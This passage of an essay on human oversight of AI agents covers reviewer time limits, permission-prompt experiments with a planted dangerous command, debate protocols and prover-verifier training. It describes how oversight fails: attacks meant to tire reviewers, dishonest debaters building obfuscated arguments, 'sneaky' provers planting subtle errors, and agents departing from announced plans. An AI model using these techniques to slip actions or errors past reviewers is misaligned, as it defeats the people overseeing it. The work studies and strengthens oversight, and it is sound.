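Bainbridge's example is the pressurised water reactor, a type of nuclear reactor in which some failures develop within a few seconds. If such a fault occurs once in ten years, *V × L* is practically zero and the inequality holds easily, yet nobody can review the response in time. A second condition is therefore necessary:

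*L ≤ T*

where *T* is the time between the moment the reviewer can see a decision and the moment when it is too late to stop or undo it.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how long *T* is. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If they have less time, they may be able to respond faster by practising on a realistic simulator until they no longer need to think about their responses. When an emergency calls for more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in the reactor case, because the fault gives no warning and even someone who had followed the plant closely all shift would be no better prepared. A plant whose failure would be unacceptable should therefore be built only with a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs.

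More staff can solve a problem of volume but not one of speed, because a hundred reviewers can't do a three-minute check in four seconds. With AI agents, *T* is mostly up to the designer. Software can hold a command to delete a database for an hour until someone has looked at it, whereas a reactor fault can't be postponed. The difficulty in most office and programming work is therefore volume. An agent defending a network against an attack is closer to the reactor case, since the attack continues while the reviewer reads.

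### Patent examiners with half the time

Some of the best evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time comes from the US Patent Office. The office allots examiners a number of hours to review each application, and each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15 percent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 and 23.4 hours at grade 14. For simple tools, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

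Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result can't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted. The office also assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners don't get easier ones.

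Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications when they had less time to review them. The share rose by 9 to 19 percentage points between grade 7 and grade 14, depending on the estimation method. The average share granted over the whole period was 68 percent.

The examiners also seem to have cut back on the slowest parts of the job. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and argue that a specialist would have combined them. The share of rejections made on this ground fell by about 4 percentage points. So did the share of cited documents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. Owners were less likely to renew patents examiners granted at higher grades, which suggests the extra patents were worth less.

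Another possible explanation is that senior examiners get less supervision. The last two promotions let them sign off on decisions alone, and their bosses may supervise them less closely even before that. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at promotions with no formal change in supervision. Grant rates then fell the longer an examiner stayed at a grade. At grade 14, they were about 7 percentage points lower after nine years than at the start. It seems more plausible that examiners gradually learn to work within the shorter time than that their bosses loosen supervision at each promotion and then slowly tighten it. A bigger weakness of the study is that nobody checked which of the extra patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

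Their results give little support to the idea of a sudden collapse. In the simplest analysis, the grant rate rose steadily with successive promotions, to 2.8, 6.4, 10.2, 13.5, 16.1 and 19 points above its starting level. But no examiner lost much more than half their time, and Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with far larger overloads.

The shortage of time led to approvals because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who can't write down a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it. Permission prompts work in much the same way, since approving takes one click and refusing leaves the developer to find another way to get the job done. An organisation could reverse this by letting unreviewed decisions lapse, which would cause delays instead of unchecked approvals.

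### A dangerous command among the prompts

Developers who supervise coding agents often decide in seconds whether to approve an action. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most users to approve individual actions. Under the new default, auto mode, software approves or blocks each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons and includes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

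The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

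The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the idea that people have a limited capacity for review, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the beginning would still have approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

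Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change to it, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. They might be more careful with their own work. But unlike most developers at work, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Some prompts take much longer to judge than to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent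 run whatever code the script contains. The reviewer has to open and read the script to find out what that code is, so the true *L* for this prompt is many minutes, even though the prompt takes two seconds to read.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's records show that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because if 99 percent of commands are harmless, an ideal reviewer would approve 99 percent.

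Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3 percent of single permission requests. People may review better when they have fewer and larger things to review, but plans also differ from permission requests in other ways. A plan comes before the work starts, it is written in ordinary language, and the user may reject it just because they would prefer a different design. The high rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones.

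### Would fewer prompts make people more careful?

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that a human reviewer can catch more dangerous actions by reviewing fewer actions overall. In the simulation, software scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 percent. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 percent of the actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software let some of them pass without review.

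As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, which supports the direction of the curve, but their catch rate started at 17 percent, not 100. If a fresh reviewer catches so little, there is less alertness to preserve by sending them fewer actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. In the experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to review every action and approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group reviewed only 10 actions flagged by a model, including all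 seven unrequested ones, and approved 46 percent of those seven. A third group set their own rules in advance, got 10.9 prompts on average, and approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's results don't contradict Turan's claim about long sessions. They suggest that cutting the number of prompts won't help much if people never examined them closely. The first group spent about eight seconds per action on average.

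Attackers can also use a high volume of decisions to get a dangerous action past a reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, or to show them summaries that look harmless. A reviewer facing an attacker can't assume that the dangerous action will come early in the day, before they are tired.

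### What to do with the other 1,840

If the company won't hire more reviewers, it can have the agent do less or the reviewer check less. The table applies the main options to the example of 2,000 actions and one reviewer.

| Remedy | What the reviewer does | What nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Checks 160 actions a day, so a day's work takes 12.5 days | Nothing |
| Group actions into plans | Checks 80 plans of 25 actions, at 6 minutes each | Actions that depart from the plan |
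| Take a random sample | Checks 160 of the 2,000 | 92 percent of the actions |
| Set standing rules | Checks whatever the rules don't settle | Everything the rules allow |
| Review only irreversible actions | Checks 100, if that is how many there are | Reversible mistakes and mislabelled actions |

Of these options, only slowing the agent down keeps Bainbridge's requirement intact, and users resist it most. A practitioner in Salerno's study complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Developers have instead been letting agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users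 let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. A company that sets a limit has to choose carefully what to count, because if it limits only the number of actions, users can put more into each one. Naito suggests combining several features that anyone can count, such as pages and references, so that no one has to judge the content before limiting the load.

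Grouping actions into plans makes the review fit the day exactly, since 80 plans at six minutes each take 480 minutes. The reviewer still has only 14.4 seconds per action, because each plan covers 25 actions. Grouping saves time only if the reviewer doesn't have to check each action, so the actions must match the plan, and they often don't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents abandoned over a quarter of the steps they had announced. If each abandoned step led to one unplanned action, about 550 actions a day would fall outside any approved plan, and reviewing those at three minutes each would take nearly 28 hours.

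Software can stop an agent that departs from its plan if the plan is specific enough to compare with the agent's actions. "Clean up the old files" is too vague because it would cover almost any deletion. Designers can also add checkpoints during a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, though that doesn't show they caught more mistakes. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions instead of pretending that they reviewed each one. This is more honest, but it doesn't help that person see more of the decisions.

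A random sample helps the reviewer estimate how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 actions are wrong and that the reviewer recognises any wrong action they see. A sample of 160 then has about an 81 percent chance of including at least one. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewer would find around 32, enough to notice if the agent was getting much worse. But if only one action that day is disastrous, the sample has a 92 percent chance of missing it. Sampling therefore works best for actions that the company can undo, because the reviewer can find a pattern of mistakes and then fix the rest.

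Standing rules settle a type of decision in advance, for example by always allowing the agent to read files in one folder and never allowing it to spend money. Yan's third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went through, 133 because the participant approved them when asked and 15 because an "allow" rule let them through. The "never" rules blocked 31. Together, the "allow" and "never" rules stopped about two-thirds of the unrequested actions they covered, while participants refused only a third of those they were asked about. The comparison is loose, because people who choose "never" may be stricter in general.

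Professional developers tend to make the opposite mistake and allow too much. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a particular language, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, is a stricter kind of standing rule that limits the damage even when nobody is watching. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. No standing rule fully accounts for context. A rule that lets the agent send emails also lets it send one with the wrong attachment, which may be a serious mistake.

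Reviewing only irreversible actions puts the reviewer's time where a mistake would do the most harm. Many developers already do something similar. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Microsoft argued for a similar policy in its response to a US government consultation, in which people would review only actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. If 100 of the 2,000 actions in the example are irreversible, reviewing them takes 300 minutes, which leaves 180 minutes for a random sample of 60 others. The reviewer still checks 160 actions a day, but these now include every irreversible one.

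It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Yan built a classifier that used a language model to sort software tools by their consequences, and tested it on a set that included many ambiguous tools. It failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. People can misjudge reversibility too. In Salerno's survey, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, presumably because reading a file changes nothing. But if the agent reads a password and passes it on, nobody can undo the disclosure. Small reversible changes can also add up until undoing them is no longer practical, for instance when other people have spent a week building on them.

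Backups help more than better labels would, because they shorten the list. One practitioner in the study relied on backups and version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code. When a deleted file is easy to restore, nobody needs to review the deletion beforehand, and *T* grows from seconds to as long as the company keeps the backup.

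## How a reviewer finds the step they dispute

Bainbridge wanted a supervisor who disagrees with a computer to be able to trace back through its decision and see how far they agree, but didn't describe how to go about it. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, and the loan officer who reviews the refusal doubts that it is right. The trace has five steps:

1. The applicant takes home $3,000 a month.
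2. Rent and living costs come to $1,900.
3. The new loan would cost $400 a month.
4. The applicant's existing debts cost $500 a month.
5. That leaves $200. The bank requires at least $300, so the answer is no.

The officer compares step 1 with the applicant's payslips, step 2 with their bank statements and step 3 with the terms of the loan, and accepts all three. Step 4 is wrong because it includes $300 a month for a car loan that the applicant paid off in March. The officer changes step 4 from $500 to $200 and reruns the decision from there. The applicant now has $500 left over each month, so the software approves the loan.

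Because the officer has found the step that made the refusal wrong, they can keep the first three steps and report that the bank's debt records are out of date, which may have affected other applicants. The rerun also shows whether the disputed step changed the decision. If the car loan had cost only $50 a month, the applicant would have had $250 left and the bank would still have refused, even though the officer was right about the step.

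A rerun is harder to interpret when a language model made the decision. The model may give a different answer even if nothing has changed, so the officer should also rerun the model a few times without the correction. The model also may not have reached its decision by the steps in its written reasoning.

### Where the error starts

Step 5 of the refusal is also wrong, but only because it uses the wrong figure from step 4; its subtraction is correct. An error starts at a step whose result is wrong even though everything it relied on was right, and later steps that use that result carry the error forward. An officer who corrected only the final sum would help this applicant but leave the mistake in the bank's records.

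An error can look more certain in later steps than in the step where it began. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a display that marks doubtful steps in a model's reasoning. One person used it to examine how a model had answered a question about 1977 baseball statistics. An early step gave a figure from memory and described it as uncertain. Later steps repeated the figure without that caveat, although the model had found no new evidence for it. Anyone who read only the later steps would have taken the figure for an established fact.

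A missing step is harder to find because there is no line to dispute. Suppose all five steps of the refusal were correct, but the applicant's partner had offered to share the loan and the software left out the partner's income. The officer could agree with every step and still approve a bad decision. To catch the omission, the officer needs their own list of what the decision should cover, preferably written before they read the trace.

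Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the trace. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to compare two designs for a chat program and present the result as a web page. The agent never produced the page, and its trace showed three failed actions in red. The first, a web search that hit a limit, was harmless because later searches worked. The other two, an overlong command and a call to a tool the agent didn't have, failed because nobody had given the agent a tool for writing files. Correcting either action would have achieved little, because the mistake was in the agent's setup.

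### Disputes about facts and values

The officer might accept all the figures but think the $300 minimum is too cautious. That disagreement is about how much risk the bank should take, which depends on how it weighs its losses against the harm of refusing people who would have repaid. No document can settle it the way a lender's statement can settle whether the applicant has paid off a car loan.

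Tracing back still helps, because the officer can rerun the decision with a minimum of $150 and see that the software would approve the loan. The disagreement is therefore entirely about the minimum, and the officer can take it to whoever sets the bank's policy. But they shouldn't correct the minimum themselves the way they corrected the car loan, because the bank would then treat this applicant more generously than others with the same finances.

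A dispute about values is easy to settle if the reviewer is the person whose values count, because nobody has to establish that the original choice was wrong. Yan and colleagues describe another developer, who disliked the visual style of a meal-suggestion app the agent had built. The developer went back to the point just before the agent started building, kept the agreed list of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent asked several questions about style and then built a version the developer preferred.

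### Searching a long trace

With five steps, the officer can read them in order. This finds the first wrong step without special equipment, but it takes one check per step. At 30 seconds per step, a trace of 1,024 steps could take eight and a half hours. If there is one error, equally likely to be at any step, the average is about half that.

Following dependencies backwards can be much quicker. The reviewer starts from a conclusion they believe is wrong and checks only the steps it relied on. If one is wrong, they check the steps it relied on, and continue until they reach a wrong step whose inputs are all correct. If each step relies on two others and the error is ten levels back, the reviewer needs at most 20 checks, or ten minutes, however many other steps the trace contains. The saving could be large for AI agents, since Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of a web agent's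 steps affected its answer.

A mathematics student who tried Chen and colleagues' display used this method on a calculation with 97 steps. The student clicked on the final answer, followed the highlighted links back and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit.

The method requires a reliable map of which steps depend on which, and it can't reach a line of reasoning that the model dropped. In the baseball example, the model collected facts about the player Roy White, then moved on without comparing him with the others. Those steps weren't connected to the final answer, so tracing back from it couldn't lead to them. The user found them by sorting the steps by importance.

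The quickest method is to halve the trace repeatedly. Suppose two parties have each done the same 1,024-step calculation and recorded the complete state of their work after every step. They started from the same state but ended with different answers. A referee compares their records at step 512. If the records match, the parties diverged in the second half, and if they don't, the parties diverged in the first half. The referee then compares the records in the middle of that half. Each comparison halves the number of steps left:

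1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten comparisons, one step is left. The two parties agreed before it and disagreed after it, so at least one of them got it wrong. For about a million steps, the referee needs 20 comparisons. The search finds the first divergence if the records never match again once they have differed. If they do match again for a while, it may find a later divergence, which still exposes a mistake.

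A reviewer without a second record can halve the trace only if they can tell whether the work is right at any midpoint. Programmers can often do this. If a bug appeared somewhere in the last 1,024 versions of a program, they test the middle version for it and continue with the half where it appeared. Each test may take seconds. But someone reviewing a long piece of written reasoning might have to read the first 512 steps to judge whether the work is right at step 512, so halving would save nothing.

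### Two machines and a referee

The halving method is useful to people who pay others to do their computing. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers without trusting any of them. If two servers return different answers, the client acts as the referee. The servers send short fingerprints of their states instead of the full states, and the fingerprints prevent them from changing their records later. Once the search narrows the dispute to one step, the client runs that step and sees which server got it wrong. The client is guaranteed the right answer as long as one server is honest. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is already in commercial use.

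*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to training AI models. A referee finds the first training step at which two companies' results differ, then the first operation within that step at which they differ. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. At each stage, the referee compares up to a hundred fingerprints at once instead of repeatedly halving the range, because fingerprints are small enough to send together.

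This works only if honest parties always get exactly the same result. Ordinary computers don't guarantee that, because rounding can make *(a + b) + c* slightly different from *a + (b + c)*, and different chips may add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues force every machine to use the same order. For a small Llama model, this added about 60 percent to the computing required.

Human reviewers and AI agents are much less uniform. One competent loan officer might subtract the applicant's debts before the living costs, and another might subtract them after. Their records would differ in the middle even though neither had made a mistake. The method also misses errors that both parties make. Two AI agents that read the same outdated debt record would agree that the applicant still had a car loan, and the referee would have no dispute to investigate.

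AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the idea to arguments in ordinary language. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI defends the change, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The defender responds by tracing the function step by step. The critic objects to a step that uses a library, the defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, and doesn't need to understand the program.

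Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge would have to read in an ideal case. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation of *s* steps, and the other points to one step as wrong. The judge reads at most

*log₂(s) + 3*

bits, a bit being a single 0 or 1. For 1,024 steps this comes to 13 bits. Ten identify the disputed step, one gives its result and two give its inputs. But each step here is a simple logical operation, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always find an error if there is one.

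Experiments with real debates have had more modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so many still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Debate helped some AI judges and seemed to hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

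These judges had to pick a side but didn't have to find a faulty step. Each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, which leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden error.

### When no single step looks wrong

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

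Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number *X*, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to say which, they would need to know something about where the factors are, and if they could do this for every *X*, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

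To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a claim that supports their answer and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. They support that claim with others of the same kind, then do the same for each of those. They end up with many plausible claims, some of them false, and don't know which ones are false.

Halving doesn't work here because nobody can say which half contains the error. Random checking doesn't help much either if only one step is wrong, since a reviewer would have to check 973 of 1,024 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If 100 steps were wrong, about 30 checks would give the same chance of finding at least one. A reviewer can therefore rely on a sample if the argument would still hold with a few wrong steps, but not if a single wrong step would invalidate it.

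In prover-estimator debate, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, another AI called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability that it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error either, the estimator can express doubt about many of the claims, and the prover can't show that any of these doubts is unreasonable.

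Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover wins under this method if it has what they call a stable argument. In a stable argument, the prover can break its claim into smaller claims that it can solve, and tiny changes in the probabilities of those claims don't affect the combined verdict. They also proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, and needs about as much computing power as its opponent.

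The drawback is that the method rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a valid argument needs all of its 1,024 steps to be true, and the estimator gives each one a probability of 99.9 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^1024, or about 36 percent, so the method rejects the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because human judgements are too imprecise to support an argument that such small doubts can defeat. But a supervisor who rejects a decision on these grounds doesn't learn which step was wrong, and so can't keep the sound part.

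### Experiments on finding the faulty step

The experiments described earlier mostly tested whether reviewers noticed that something was wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also asked people where the error was. They gave each of 125 university students ten solutions to school maths problems, such as working out the area of a bathroom floor from the number and size of its tiles. Nine of the ten contained a planted error. Each student used one of four displays: ordinary text, text that appeared one step at a time, lines resembling computer code, or a graph with lines showing which numbers went into which calculations.

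| Display | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The figures for finding the faulty step are the most informative. A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90 percent of them correctly, which is better than any group did. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed at random which step was faulty would have been right at most a quarter of the time.

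The graph did best, but people who saw the text in steps without a graph improved about two-thirds as much. All three new displays also showed the problem beside the solution, summarised its numbers and gave each quantity its own colour, so these features may have helped more than the graph did. The differences in time were small and could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same statistical test result for accuracy, finding the step and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three.

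These were easy cases. The students had studied mathematics beyond high school and were checking short solutions to children's arithmetic problems, with everything they needed on the screen. Even with the graph, they missed the faulty step about one time in seven.

VibeTrace, a display developed by Yan and colleagues, shows a coding agent's work as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. They tested it on records of real coding sessions. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, half with VibeTrace and half with an ordinary log. They got 95 percent right with VibeTrace and 76 percent with the log, and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7.

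This is a large improvement in both speed and accuracy, which the displays in earlier experiments rarely achieved. But the questions also covered what the agent had done and why it had failed, so 95 percent isn't the success rate for locating errors. The multiple-choice answers also narrowed the search. Red helps most with failures the software has already detected, and a wrong figure in a successful action would stay the normal colour.

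Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, gave people a harder task with no answers to choose from. Their debugger lets a developer pause an agent, step through its actions one at a time, edit its instructions and see how each action changed its files. Twelve people examined recorded runs in which an agent had failed because of a bug in the program that controlled it. They had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs. Those using ordinary logs found 2 out of 12, and those using the debugger found 6 out of 10, after the researchers excluded one person who already knew the agents.

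Hutter and Pradel report the difference as statistically significant for each bug, but a difference between one success in six people and three in five could easily be due to chance. Their explanation for the improvement is still plausible. In one run, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. The log contained the success message, while the debugger also showed that the files hadn't changed. People could find the fault by comparing the agent's record with the files themselves, much as a referee compares two servers' records.

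The debugger barely improved people's general understanding of what an agent had done. On a separate set of questions about a third agent's work, the debugger group scored 67 percent and the other group 64 percent. A display can therefore help people find a fault without helping them understand the whole trace much better.

### Software that marks suspicious steps

Reviewers can also use software to narrow the search. Chen and colleagues built a program that splits a model's reasoning into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims with a web search and translates logical steps into formulas for another program to test. They tried it on 13 reasoning traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, in which people had already marked the errors.

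The program found about 80 percent of the errors, but only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, it found 66 percent of the errors, and 43 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a different prompt, adapted from a test of longer passages, it found only 4 percent of the errors.

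Suppose a trace of 100 sentences contains ten errors. At these rates, Chen and colleagues' program would flag about 26 sentences, eight of which would contain real errors. A reviewer who checked only those 26 would miss the other two errors. Many of the false alarms occur because the program is strict by design. It flags a factual claim if it finds no sources or conflicting ones, and it flags a logical step if the step depends on an unstated assumption, even though people often leave obvious assumptions unstated.

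All these results come from GPT-5, and models have improved considerably since then, so newer ones may do much better. It is less clear how much the flags help people. Sixteen people who tried the display gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no comparison group read the plain text. One participant complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to see which steps they connected.

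### A dispute with a known address

Finding a faulty step in a mathematical proof usually settles the dispute. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the current version's authors found the error and corrected the definition, and a footnote in the paper now explains the change.

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows that people can agree on which step they dispute and still not resolve it. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which *a + b = c*. Let *r* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In 1 + 8 = 9, *r* is 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture is that, for any exponent greater than 1, *c* is larger than *r* raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

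In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that offered a proof of the abc conjecture. Several mathematicians who tried to read them got stuck at the same place, the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing it with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof treats several copies of the same object as different. In their view, the copies can be treated as one object without losing anything, and the inequality the proof needs then no longer follows. Mochizuki replied that the copies have to stay separate and that treating them as one destroys the argument.

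Mochizuki and his critics had narrowed a dispute about hundreds of pages to one corollary, but no referee could settle it by running the step, because the two sides disagreed about which simplifications the step allows. A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute printed the papers in 2021, and Scholze repeated the objection in a review the same year. At the end of 2025, the two sides still disagreed, and most specialists outside Mochizuki's circle did not accept the proof.

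Mochizuki has since endorsed translating the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A complete translation would show whether the corollary follows from the definitions in the Lean version, though people could still argue about whether those definitions match the papers. Proving the abc conjecture another way wouldn't settle the dispute, because Mochizuki's step could be invalid even if the conjecture is true. The loan officer's objection to the $300 minimum is easier to settle, because somebody at the bank has the authority to decide.

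## What followable decisions cost

The bank's five-step calculation is easy to check, but a more complicated program might predict better who will repay. If the bank keeps the simpler calculation, it may refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who won't. Decisions that officers can follow can also take more computing, keep applicants waiting longer and use up the officers' time. These four problems have different remedies. Faster computers reduce the computing bill and the delay but don't correct a bad decision, and extra officers help only if they can tell which decisions are bad.

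### When checking adds to the work

Checking a computer's decisions takes work, which can cancel the benefit of its help. This happened in the Ephrath study that Bainbridge cites, where operators made the decisions themselves and also checked the computer's. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to make a decision and two to check the computer's. Doing both takes six minutes, two more than working without the computer. The computer saves time only if the operator checks its decision instead of making their own.

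Bainbridge reports the finding in one sentence and cites only a talk, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. In other experiments, help was useful when people were busy. In one by Ephrath and L. R. Young (1981), people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. *Pilot decision making in a computer-aided flight management situation* also reports better performance with a computer as a back-up decision maker. The computer may have helped by taking over some of the pilot's decisions.

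But people don't always accept help when they most need it. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

Followable steps can reduce this labour by making checks quicker, as the highlighted web pages in HANSEL did. Reviewers lose this saving if they also redo the task.

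### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the performance a system loses when its developers make its output followable. Kirchner and colleagues measured it in language models that solved grade-school maths problems. They credit the idea to an earlier essay by Jan Leike, a member of the group.

Researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, and it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right.

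To test how much this mattered to readers, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The judges saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and made almost 16,000 judgements. They reliably judged solutions from the model as it was before this training, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. The decline was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reviewer is most useful.

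Kirchner and colleagues then used their prover-verifier game to train a model to be accurate and readable at once. The prover was a large model, and in most runs the verifier had roughly a thousandth of its training computation. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier practised on right and wrong solutions until it could score how likely each was to be correct.
2. The prover practised convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.
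3. The prover's new solutions went into the practice material for the next round, and a fresh copy of the verifier started again from there.

The small verifier stands in for a human reader who knows less than the model. A solution has to spell out its steps for such a verifier to judge it, and the sneaky prover forces the verifier to check for real mistakes instead of relying on a confident style.

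Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly, then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds it up to four gallons. The right figure is about 2.9, so they need only three. In a pilot study, ten human judges also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, though the researchers think the study's design may have been flawed.

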